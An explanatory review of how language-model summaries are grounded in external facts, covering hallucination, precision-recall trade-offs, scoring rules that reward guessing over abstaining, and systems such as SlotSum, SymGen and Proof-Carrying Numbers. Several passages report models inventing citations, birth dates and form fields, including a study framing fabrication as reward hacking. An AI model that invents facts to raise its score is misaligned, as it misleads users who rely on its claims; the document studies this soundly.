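# Grounding language-model output in external facts, and the trade-off between factual precision and recall

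## Unsupported facts, grounding, and how precision and recall are counted

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. It can write a fluent entity summary, which is a short description of one person, place, organisation or thing, like the opening of an encyclopedia article. Some of the dates, places and titles in that summary may have no basis in any source. Researchers usually call these hallucinations. The common remedy is grounding, which makes the text depend on facts from outside the model, either in documents or in a database. Grounding removes many false statements, but no source covers everything. Where a fact is missing, the writer of the summary (a person or a program) must leave it out, guess it or state it less exactly. This choice affects both precision, the share of the text's claims that are correct, and recall,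 the share of the relevant facts that the text contains, and raising one often lowers the other.

### Why a model supplies a false birth year

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested about thirty models on his own life, the only one he could check completely. He sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the false statements by hand. He was born in 1981, but two models gave the year as 1978. He took his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but various models dated it to 2007 or 2009, or placed it in Lille or Bordeaux. One model listed awards he never won.

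These errors are all plausible. The birth year is off by three years, the doctorate by one, and the wrong universities are real French universities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why such errors are to be expected. Biographies nearly always give a birth date near the start, so a model easily learns that a date comes next. But it can't infer which date, because nothing else about a person predicts it. A model can learn spelling and grammar from many examples because they follow patterns, but a birthday is arbitrary, so the model must have seen that particular fact often enough to store it.

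They also put a number on this for a base model, one that has learned to predict text and has had no further training. Its error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In symbols, with probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

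where sr is the share of one-off facts, |E| is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its data. The idea behind the bound comes from Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. A model with well-matched probabilities has to reserve about that much probability for birthdays it has never seen. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, nearly all of it lands on errors.

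The result applies only to base models in a simplified setting. Later training can reduce the errors, and Monperrus found no false statements from thirteen of the models in his ranking. Facts mentioned only once also don't account for all the errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these usually get many mentions. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

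### Supported and true

Monperrus could compare each claim with the truth, but most checkers have only a document, so they can judge only whether the document backs the claim. An unsupported claim is one the chosen source does not back, whether or not the claim is true.

In an example from *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), the summarising model BART changed "Mr Juncker", from a news article about asylum seekers, to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, but the article contains neither.

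To see how common this is, two of the three researchers and three graduate students labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries. The source article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and labelled false, which included anything the annotators could not confirm or refute online. The remaining 1.9% misused something in the article. An unsupported detail was therefore about as likely to be true as false, and deleting them all would have removed 441 true details along with 421 false or unverifiable ones. That even split probably does not hold for obscure people, because a software researcher's birth year appears in far fewer texts than a well-known politician's office and first name.

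A grounded claim can also be false, because the source that fully supports it may be wrong. Monperrus cites possible errors in public records as a reason for using his own memory as the standard.

### Two kinds of source, and what to do about gaps

Without grounding, a model relies on parametric knowledge, what it can state from its trained weights alone. Grounding in text usually means retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. Grounding in structured facts uses a knowledge base, a store of entries in the form (subject, relation, value), such as (Paris, population, 2,047,602).

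Retrieved text covers more than a knowledge base, but the model can misread it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2024) gives an example in which a model summarised web pages about Peter Wichers, who comes from Sweden, and called him American. The pages contained the phrase "from Atlanta and Baltimore", which the model attached to the wrong thing. This kind of error is less likely with a knowledge base, because a query for Wichers's nationality returns either a value or nothing, and a program can detect when the value is missing.

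Running text does not show where information is missing. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of tools that extract facts from medical papers, lists missing information among the reported triggers of hallucination. For example, models trained on reports of randomised trials supplied typical trial details when given a paper that did not describe a trial. Retrieval does not eliminate fabrication in legal research. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites fabrication rates of 17 to 33% for commercial research tools that query a case-law database before answering.

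The summary can be treated as a text with slots, marked places that each hold one fact. If the source gives Monperrus's university but not his birth year, the writer can leave the birth-year slot empty. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to state a fact or to answer at all. The writer can also guess a year, such as 1978, or write something less exact, such as "born around 1980", which is much more likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast "September 30" with the less exact "Sometime in autumn".

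### Precision, recall and F1

Counting only errors would favour a model that says nothing. One of the models that Monperrus queried replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, so it made no errors about his life but gave no information about it either. Length matters too. The longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest and had at least ten errors, while the shortest had none.

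A fair count needs a unit and two ratios. The unit is the atomic claim, a short statement carrying a single piece of information. "Monperrus took his doctorate at Rennes in 2008" contains at least two, the place and the year. Scoring systems such as FActScore automate the splitting and the checking. Factual precision is then the share of the claims in a text that are supported. Factual recall is the share of the facts that ought to be in the text that are in it. F1 merges the two into one score as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it in terms of counts, and for a summary their formula comes to

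F1 = 2 × correct claims / (claims made + facts due).

Suppose a summary should contain ten facts, but the source contains only six of them. The writer states those six correctly and must decide what to do about the other four.

| What the writer does with the four gaps | Claims made | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them blank | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Guesses, right half the time | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
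| Guesses, right a quarter of the time | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Guessing with 50% accuracy adds two false statements to the summary but still raises F1 above the score for leaving blanks. At 25% accuracy, guessing adds three false statements and lowers F1 below that score.

The table assumes that the grader has a reference list of all ten facts. A grader who has only the writer's source, with its six facts, cannot credit a correct guess. This grader gives the blank version 1.0 on every measure. The guessing version gets a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1.0, so its F1 is 0.75 regardless of how many guesses were correct. Two evaluations can therefore rank the same pair of summaries in opposite orders, simply because one measures support by the writer's source and the other measures agreement with a fuller record.

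### When a guess pays

Suppose a guess for one slot is right with probability p. Two common kinds of scoring give different minimum values of p for printing the guess.

Under a points system, let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one lose c, and a blank earn b. A guess earns p − (1 − p)c on average, and it beats the blank when

p − (1 − p)c > b, which rearranges to p > (b + c)/(1 + c).

When a right answer scores 1 and wrong answers and blanks both score 0, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the threshold rises to 0.5, and if they score −3, it rises to 0.75. In the human evaluation of their system SlotSum, Zhu and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 where the summary left the question unanswerable. They meant the 0.1 to recognise that a gap does not mislead anyone,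 but it sets the threshold at only 0.1.

The same arithmetic applies to less exact answers once the grader decides how much credit to give them. Suppose a writer has a 25% chance of naming the right date and a 90% chance of naming the right season. A correct date earns one point, a correct season earns half a point, and a wrong answer loses one point. On average, naming a date scores −0.5, leaving the answer blank scores 0, and naming a season scores 0.35. If the grader gives no credit for a correct season, naming one averages −0.1, so a writer optimising the score will leave the answer blank.

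For F1 the calculation runs on the whole summary. Let T be the number of correct claims so far, C the number of claims made and N the number of facts due, so that F1 is 2T/(C + N). One more guess adds p to the expected number of correct claims and 1 to the number of claims made. It raises F1 when

(T + p)/(C + N + 1) > T/(C + N), which simplifies to p > T/(C + N).

The right-hand side is half the current F1. In the ten-fact example it is 6/16, or 0.375, which is why guesses at 50% helped and guesses at 25% hurt. Lipton and colleagues prove the matching result that, for classifiers whose probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. Since F1 never exceeds 1, the cut-off never exceeds 0.5. A writer who maximises F1 will therefore include some claims that are more likely wrong than right, which in the example are those with a 37.5% to 50% chance of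 being correct.

F1 also rewards more speculation when the writer knows less about a person. If the source holds nine of the ten facts, F1 starts at 0.95 and a guess needs about a 47% chance of being right to be worth adding. If it holds only two, F1 starts at 0.33 and a 17% chance is enough. Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a classifier with no information about a label does best on F1 by applying the label to everything. They call the practical result "far from desirable" in their case study, which assigned subject headings to biomedical articles.

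### The argument about grading

Kalai and colleagues apply the points calculation to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well on average as leaving a blank. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same observation about four other widely used tests. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so if their analysis is right, developers end up selecting for guessing.

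A comparison in the 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore had higher accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini attempted nearly everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, slightly ahead of o4-mini on accuracy. It answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, a success rate of about 9% on the extra attempts. This was below the threshold for raising F1, which is half the original F1, or about 12%. F1 therefore fell from 0.23 to 0.22 while accuracy rose.

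They propose stating the scoring in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a blank scores zero, which is the points formula with b = 0. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the later version.) To test the idea, they had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the questions didn't state the scoring, this lowered accuracy for all four models, from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4, but with one point deducted per error it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. When the questions stated the scoring, the method helped every model at every penalty, including zero.

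The models did not keep to the stated threshold. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored.

Some critics accept the arithmetic but object to the remedy. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* agrees that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would harm the user's experience. This is in effect a dispute about b, the value of a blank, because a person who came for an answer may place little value on not getting one.

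Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the view that incentives cause hallucination. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, always produces a next word, and they hold that its probabilities reflect patterns of wording, not knowledge. If so, rewarding abstention would give it no basis for deciding when to abstain. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. Their "Licensing Oracle" compares claims with a store of facts and forces abstention when a claim fails, and they report that it let no false answers through.

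The GPT-5-mini figures are evidence against the stronger claim. When left to choose, the model was right on 43% of the questions it answered, against about 9% of those it added under pressure, so its abstentions were related to what it knew. The weaker claim seems correct, since no scoring scheme can teach a model an unlisted birthday. Kalai and colleagues would probably agree. Their preprint describes a program that uses a fixed question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but every fact missing from its database lowers its recall.

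There is less evidence on whether scoring incentives caused the guessing in today's models. Naboulsi put 900 questions to models saved at successive stages of training and counted invented citations. Training after the base stage raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had preregistered a prediction that the rise would concentrate where fabrication is most tempting, but it did not. The same overall rise could occur if the models had merely learned to follow instructions, and so to produce citations on request. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

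*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of that kind, but on mathematics and other question sets rather than citations. In the experiment, varying the reward for "I don't know" (b in the points formula) directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

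## SlotSum: writing a template first, then filling or emptying its slots

SlotSum, a system by Zhu and colleagues, separates the wording of a summary from its facts. One model reads web pages about a person and writes a template, a summary with named slots where the facts belong. A second model proposes a value for each slot. A program then looks up each slot in a table of trusted facts and replaces the proposed value if it finds an entry. If it finds none, SlotSum can either leave the slot blank or keep the second model's guess. The rest of the summary is the same either way, so comparing the two settings shows the effect of guessing facts rather than omitting them.

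The experiments used BART, T5 and PEGASUS, now outdated models from around 2020 that had to learn the task from thousands of examples. Zhu and colleagues left out ChatGPT because it seemed to have memorised the reference texts. Given only the name of the Spanish footballer Marc Muniesa, it produced his correct birth date, which every model in their comparison got wrong. Developers still use templates, and systems from 2025 and 2026 have had several of SlotSum's problems despite using much stronger models.

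### Turning finished summaries into templates

Zhu and colleagues made training examples for the template writer from existing Wikipedia openings. For each person, they had a list of facts in the form (k, v), where k names a feature and v is its value, such as (birth_date, 27 March 1992). For each value, a program found the most similar stretch of the Wikipedia text and replaced it with a slot named k if the similarity was at least 0.8.

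The matching has to be approximate because an article and a table often write the same fact differently. The similarity of two strings a and b is

sim(a, b) = 1 − L(a, b)/(Len(a) + Len(b))

where Len counts characters and L is the smallest number of single-character insertions and deletions that turns one string into the other. Before comparing, the program sorts the words of each string. "27 March 1992" and "March 27, 1992" then differ only by a comma and score 1 − 1/27, or 0.96. Without the sorting they would score 0.74, and the date would stay in the template as ordinary text.

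Some real matches still fall below the threshold. "Marc Muniesa" and "Marc Muniesa Martínez" score 1 − 9/33, or 0.73, so the short name stays as plain text in a summary unless the table also lists it. Two dates exactly a year apart score 0.92, high enough to match, but this does little harm at this stage because the template keeps the slot's name and drops the date.

BART then learns to turn web pages into these templates. The slots in its training templates have names but no values, so BART cannot learn the table's values from them. Facts that the matching missed or the table lacked remain in the templates as ordinary words, so BART learns to write them itself.

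### Three ways to fill a slot

The slot predictor is another sequence-to-sequence model, which takes text as input and generates text. Given the person's name, the slot's name and the web pages, it outputs a value. All the slots in its training data had known values, so its training did not teach it to indicate when the pages don't contain the answer.

In the next step, correction, the program compares the slot's name with the feature names in the table and accepts an entry if the two names have a similarity above 0.8. If the formula for names is the same as for facts, "birth_date" matches "birthdate" (0.95) but not "death_date" (0.70). "fullname" doesn't match "name" (0.67) either, although either entry could often fill the slot.

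Let v_c be the table's value for a slot, v_p the predicted value, and K_c the set of slots for which the program found an entry. The three strategies are then:

- Discard: v = v_c if k is in K_c, and an empty string otherwise.
- Predict: v = v_c if k is in K_c, and v_p otherwise.
- All-Predict: v = v_p for every slot, with no table.

For Muniesa, the template writer produced the slots FULLNAME, BIRTH_DATE and CURRENTCLUB. All-Predict filled them with "marc de los angeles muniesa", "23 june 1989" and "stoke city", so only the club was right. Discard and Predict printed the same text as each other because the table had entries for all three slots, including the correct name, Marc Muniesa Martínez, and date, 27 March 1992.

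Predict and Discard would have given different results if the table had lacked Marc Muniesa's birth date. Predict would have kept 23 June 1989, which is nearly three years too early. Discard would have printed "marc muniesa martínez ( born )", because emptying a slot removes the fact but leaves the words around it.

### The dataset and the scores

Zhu and colleagues built the WikiFactSum dataset by combining web pages and reference summaries from WikiSum with tables from WikiBio, a collection of biographies with their Wikipedia infoboxes. They kept only artists and footballers, and joined two entries when the word overlap between their summaries exceeded 0.8. The dataset covers 27,372 people, 2,741 of them set aside for testing.

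The reference summaries are short, averaging about 26 words and 3.06 slots, although the average table lists more than 13 facts. Names and birth dates each fill a slot in almost four-fifths of the summaries, and together they make up 52% of all slots. The results therefore depend heavily on these two kinds of fact, which an infobox nearly always contains.

| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | FactCC | Completeness (1–5) | Questions (out of 3) |
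|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no template | 45.96 | 0.911 | 0.871 | 0.416 | 5.00 | 1.458 |
| All-Predict | 46.14 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.207 | 4.73 | 1.460 |
| Predict | 59.53 | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.559 | 4.80 | 2.075 |
| Discard | 59.91 | 0.929 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.33 | 2.048 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. BERTScore also counts words of similar meaning as partial matches. Its precision averages the match scores over the words in the summary, and its recall averages them over the words in the reference. FactCC is a classifier that checks for conflicts between a summary and its source documents. For the last two columns, three annotators rated how informative each summary was and tried to answer three questions about the person using only the summary.

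The table of facts made a large difference. Discard and Predict both scored about 14 points higher than BART on ROUGE-1, and annotators could answer more questions from their summaries. Discard was slightly ahead of Predict on ROUGE-1, BERTScore precision and FactCC, while Predict was ahead on BERTScore recall, completeness and the number of questions annotators could answer. This fits the idea that blanks protect precision and guesses add recall, but the differences are small except on completeness.

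### What the scores can support

All-Predict is the only strategy that, like BART, works from the web pages alone. It matched BART on ROUGE-1 and on the questions, which suggests that the improvement came from the table and that writing a template first did not by itself produce more correct facts.

That table was also unusually well suited to the task, because Zhu and colleagues used the same infoboxes first to decide which parts of the reference summaries should become slots and then to correct the slots. A template writer trained this way tends to create slots for the kinds of fact that the infoboxes hold. A general knowledge base would have more gaps and different feature names, so Discard's blanks and Predict's guesses would matter more.

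Zhu and colleagues do not appear to report the share of slots that Discard left empty, which is needed to judge how much it lowers recall. The two strategies differ only in those slots, and their ROUGE-1 scores are 0.38 points apart, so the share was probably small. Yet completeness fell from 4.80 to 4.33, which suggests that annotators noticed the gaps.

The human study was too small to show which of the two systems was better. It covered 20 people, with three questions and three annotators for each, giving 180 answers per system. Predict's lead of 0.027 points per person equals about two of those answers.

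Its scoring also favoured guessing, because a blank earned 0.1 points and any guess with more than a 10% chance of being right earned more on average. All-Predict's score of 1.460 implies that annotators got between 43% and 49% of the answers right, depending on how many of the rest were blanks. If the guesses in uncorrected slots were about as accurate, they were well above the 10% threshold. If each wrong answer had lost a point, the threshold would have been 55%, and Discard would probably have scored higher.

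Predict's higher BERTScore recall does not show that it adds correct facts, because a wrong date can also raise the score. BERTScore reflects similarity of wording, and "born 23 june 1989" is much closer to "born 27 march 1992" than a blank is.

FactCC is meant to detect factual errors, but its scores here did not match the human evaluation. It gave PEGASUS 0.454, more than BART, although PEGASUS had the lowest question score of any system and described Muniesa as a Scottish footballer named "ryan marcesa". It also gave All-Predict half of BART's score, even though annotators had answered questions equally well from both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a template leads the system to state more facts, which the slot predictor then makes up. But in the completeness ratings, annotators found All-Predict's summaries less informative than BART's, which does not fit this explanation.

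### Slots that no fact can fill

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues does fit it. They gave the plain models the names of all the features in a person's table, but none of the values. BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 45.96 to 48.05, while its FactCC fell from 0.416 to 0.304. PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 also rose and its FactCC fell from 0.454 to 0.376, while T5's FactCC barely changed. A model given the word "birth_place" tends to write a birth place, which makes the summary look more like the reference, but the model may have had to invent the place.

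Much newer models do this too. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models questions whose answers were not in the input. In one set, the input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and the question was how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in ordinary prose, but in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with required fields for public sentiment, main themes and a typical reply.

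When every field in a form also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers altogether, but the nine open-weight models in the test still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials. Allowing a blank therefore does not ensure that a model will leave one, and a developer who relies on abstention has to measure how often the chosen model abstains.

The model's answers also depended on the type of field. In a second set of questions, about untranscribed support calls, GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from a fixed list in all 20 trials. In the customer quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quotation was available. SlotSum's slots also accept any text, so a current model could in principle write "unknown" for a birth date.

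Some models abstained by refusing to fill in the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose in all 40 trials of the social media set, explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly. It invented nothing, but a program expecting a completed form would have received no usable data. The same response to a biography template would leave out the known facts along with the missing one.

### Facts that have no slot

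Muniesa's summary also gets his nationality wrong. The phrase "a portuguese professional footballer" was ordinary text in the template, so filling or emptying slots could not correct it, and the error survived in all three versions. His table had no entry for nationality. Across the dataset, nationality became a slot in fewer than 10% of summaries, so the template writer had mostly learned to write it as ordinary text. BART, which wrote without a template, got his nationality right.

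Discard removes unsupported values from slots, but the template may state other facts that are never checked, so the output can still contain unsupported claims.

Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, found the same fault with a current model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. They produce hospital discharge letters about imaginary patients to test software that removes personal details from medical records. A program generates the patient and gives the model the types of personal detail to include, but not the details themselves. The model writes the letter with placeholders, and the program fills them in.

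Of 1,150 letters, 75 contained personal details outside the placeholders, for a total of 88 details. Of these, 47 were ages, mostly in letters for which the program had provided no age placeholder. A discharge letter normally mentions the patient's age, so the model made one up and wrote it as ordinary text, much as SlotSum's template writer did with Muniesa's nationality.

Lehmann and Werthebach found these details by hiding the filled placeholders in each letter and having a second language model report anything personal that remained. All 75 letters it flagged did contain such details. They discarded those letters, which was easy because the patients were fictional. A program summarising a real person's life would have to repair or delete the affected sentence instead.

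Placeholders still reduced the problem. On 100 patient profiles, the checks flagged 9% of the letters written with placeholders, compared with 21% when the model received the actual details, wrote the whole letter and listed the personal details itself. In this comparison, a flag means a personal detail was missing from the labels, whether or not the model invented it.

### Showing the writer the facts

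SlotSum's template writer is at a disadvantage because it never sees the table. When Zhu and colleagues added the complete table to every model's input, plain BART reached a ROUGE-1 of 69.88, against 68.08 for Discard and 68.20 for Predict. Its FactCC was also higher, at 0.842 against 0.787 and 0.773. They attribute the difference to fluency, since inserting values into fixed slots makes sentences stiffer. All-Predict reached a ROUGE-1 of only 53.81 in this setting, which suggests the slot predictor is the weakest part of the system.

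A template is useful even when BART has the table as input, because BART generates each value word by word and can get one wrong. A program that fills the template's slots copies each value exactly and records where it came from.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) combined the two. In its method, SymGen, a language model sees the whole table but writes a field's name in double braces wherever a value belongs. A program then replaces each name with its value. If the model refers to a field that does not exist, the program can print "undefined", which serves the same purpose as SlotSum's blank but is easier to notice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do this from instructions and at most a few examples, with no further training.

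In summaries of 20 basketball games, annotators judged that more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched the table for matching values after the text was written found the right field 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number often appears in several places. Readers who could see the source of each number took 20% less time to decide whether a summary contained an error, but they were no better at spotting one.

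Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen's effect on precision and recall by having GPT-3.5 write obituaries and then answer questions from them. They used altered data on 167 famous scientists, so that a model relying on its parametric knowledge would give wrong answers. With two examples in the prompt, 6.76% of the questions had no answer in the SymGen texts, compared with 5.53% for ordinary writing. The share of correct answers was 78.61% with SymGen and 79.34% with ordinary writing.

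They conclude that SymGen seems to favour precision over recall, but with two examples the gain in precision is slight. About 84.3% of the answered questions were right with SymGen and 84.0% without it. With no examples, precision rose more, from about 80% to 84%, and the share of unanswered questions rose by only half a percentage point. The method also doesn't check the words between references, so a model could still write "portuguese" there.

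Hiding facts from the model that writes the text can also lose facts that the source contains. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, replaced names, order numbers and products in customer complaints with placeholders. Small Llama models then wrote a formal or sympathetic reply, and a program restored the original values wherever the model had kept the placeholders. The replies contained more of the facts than those written with style control alone, but the recovery rate remained modest.

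### Moving more decisions from the model to a program

Even a correctly copied value can mislead if the model chooses the wrong one. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a brain-scan study of obesity. An initial analysis found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between obese and normal-weight people. After adjustment for body mass index, which had defined the two groups, only 8 remained. A template that prints only the first number misrepresents what the study found, even though the number is accurate.

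They compared two ways of writing such reports. In the slot version, a language model selects values for a set of slots and a program prints them. In the "claim-locked" version, a program fixes each claim, including its numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may state it. The language model then adds only the connecting sentences.

For the brain-scan reports, the overlap between the numbers in repeated runs was 61.1% with slots and 98.5% with locked claims. Fan and colleagues point out that their design almost guarantees a high figure, and that a report can be consistently wrong. The results for clinical-trial summaries are more informative. Out of 120 reports per method, the direction of the effect was reversed in 17 with slots, 14 with free writing and none with locked claims. A manual check put the rate of harmful invented results at about 2.5% for slots, 5.9%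 for free writing and zero for locked claims.

The claim-locked program creates a claim only if the data support every part of it, so it omits the whole statement when data are missing and doesn't leave a fragment like "( born )". The evaluation measures stability, wording and errors but doesn't count the findings that a locked report omits, so the loss of recall is unknown.

In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), several language models work together to write and test a Python program that turns entries such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) into sentences. Once the program passes its tests, it runs without any language model. Its fixed wording can still contain a mistake, but the program cannot make up a new nationality for each person.

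Six specialists examined 100 of the program's texts and found no hallucinations, but six texts left out a fact from the data. The language model Llama 3.3, working directly from the entries, also left out facts in six texts, and it produced major hallucinations in five and minor ones in seven. On this evidence, the gain in precision did not reduce recall. However, an automatic judge working through the full test set found omissions in more of the program's texts than Llama's (11.1% versus 8.0%), though it found unsupported additions in fewer (2.9% versus 4.4%). Two software engineers were able to correct every omission the specialists had found in the program's texts, usually within five minutes each. Both evaluations measure recall against the entries supplied, so a fact missing from the data does not lower the score.

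When the data lack a fact, a system can also print the guess and show that nothing supports it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes this for statistics. The language model tags each number with a pointer to a database entry. Before the text appears on screen, a program compares each tagged number with its entry and marks those that match as verified. A number without a tag stays in the text unmarked. Under this scheme, a birth year that Predict had guessed would appear without the mark, so the reader could see that it lacked support.

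The rules for agreement can allow rounded or approximate figures. The World Bank gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. A strict rule accepts only that figure, while a looser one also accepts "6%", or a nearby value after the word "about". Solatorio proves that tightening the rule can only shrink the set of verified numbers. A dose of medicine might need the strict rule, while a newspaper article might need the looser one. Solatorio warns that if the model often fails to attach its tags, many correct numbers will appear unverified.

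## Biographies from Wikipedia infoboxes: reference texts that say more than the table

SlotSum took its tables of facts from WikiBio, a dataset made for the simpler task of writing the first sentence of a person's Wikipedia article from its infobox. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced the task and trained a model to imitate the real first sentences. Those sentences often contain facts that the infobox lacks, so a model trained to imitate them also learns to add facts. Several early methods for reducing unsupported claims tried to correct this. Current language models can write from a table without being trained to imitate reference sentences. They rarely omit a fact from a short list, but they still add details that the table lacks.

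### How imitation teaches a model to invent

WikiBio contains 728,321 biographies from the English Wikipedia of September 2015. The average infobox has about 20 fields and 53 words, counting punctuation marks. The average first sentence has 26 words, and only about a third of them also appear in the infobox. Some of the other words are function words such as "was" and "the", but many carry information.

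Lebret and colleagues trained their model to minimise

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | earlier words, infobox)

where wₜ is the t-th word of the real sentence, which researchers call the reference. L falls when the model gives the reference's words a higher probability. Every word counts equally. As Lebret and colleagues pointed out, this makes a wrong nationality or occupation no worse than a wrong "a" or "the".

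*Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Frank Lino, whose infobox contains his name, date and place of birth, and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". The reference text describes him as "a Sicilian-American Caporegime in the Bonanno crime family" and adds that he became an informant. Nothing in the infobox supports this, but training still makes the model more likely to produce those words. Over many such examples, it learns to write an occupation after "is a" whether or not the infobox lists one. An ordinary model trained on WikiBio described Lino as a "criminal defense attorney", perhaps because of the word "FBI".

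A model that makes better use of the infobox can guess missing facts more accurately, but it is still guessing. The infobox of the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes did not state his occupation directly. One version of Lebret and colleagues' model described him as an Australian rules footballer who played for Carlton. Another version, which took account of all the field names and words in the infobox, correctly called him a British computer scientist. Both versions copied his birth date, 21 November 1914, from the infobox, but the reference text gives 21 March, so an infobox and its reference text can also contradict each other.

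*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) estimates how often WikiBio references contain information that a reader could not infer from the table. Three crowd workers judged each example, and by majority vote, 62% of the references contained such information. The figure is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what a reader could infer. In a separate comparison, workers chose the better of two sentences and counted extra information against a sentence even if it was true. They preferred the best model's output to Wikipedia's own sentences.

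Other datasets avoid the problem by starting from the facts. For WebNLG, people wrote short texts expressing sets of one to seven knowledge-base entries, or triples. DART combines WebNLG with material from other sources. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) chose these two because their texts and facts match closely, and they give figures for datasets that match less well. In TekGen, the average text mentions 0.84 entities and 0.92 relations that its triples lack. In GenWiki, 65.1% of the text is impossible to guess from the triples, and 58.1% of the triples never appear in the text, so a model trained on it could learn to omit facts as well as add them.

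Matching the texts to the data does not remove every error. Tian and colleagues note that models trained on ToTTo, a dataset with cleaned reference sentences, also invented facts. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) reports that omission was the main error with E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions.

### Scoring against the table as well as the reference

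References that contain facts missing from the table also distort evaluation. ROUGE and a similar score, BLEU, measure only overlap with the reference, so they penalise a faithful sentence for omitting those facts and give no credit for correct facts that the reference omits.

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT to correct both faults. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, as follows:

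1. For each n-gram g, compute w(g), the share of its words that occur in the table.
2. For precision, give each n-gram in the output 1 point if it is in the reference and w(g) points if it is not, then take the average.
3. For recall against the reference, compute the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, weighting each by w(g). Phrases with no words from the table have a weight of zero, so leaving them out costs nothing.
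4. For recall against the table, compute the share of each entry's words that appear in the output in the right order, then average over the entries.
5. Combine the two recalls as R = R_ref^(1−λ) × R_table^λ, and take the harmonic mean of R and precision.

Steps 2 and 3 use n-grams of one to four words and combine the four results with a geometric mean. The weight λ depends on how much of the table the reference covers. The more it covers, the more weight the reference gets relative to the table. For WikiBio, λ averages about 0.6.

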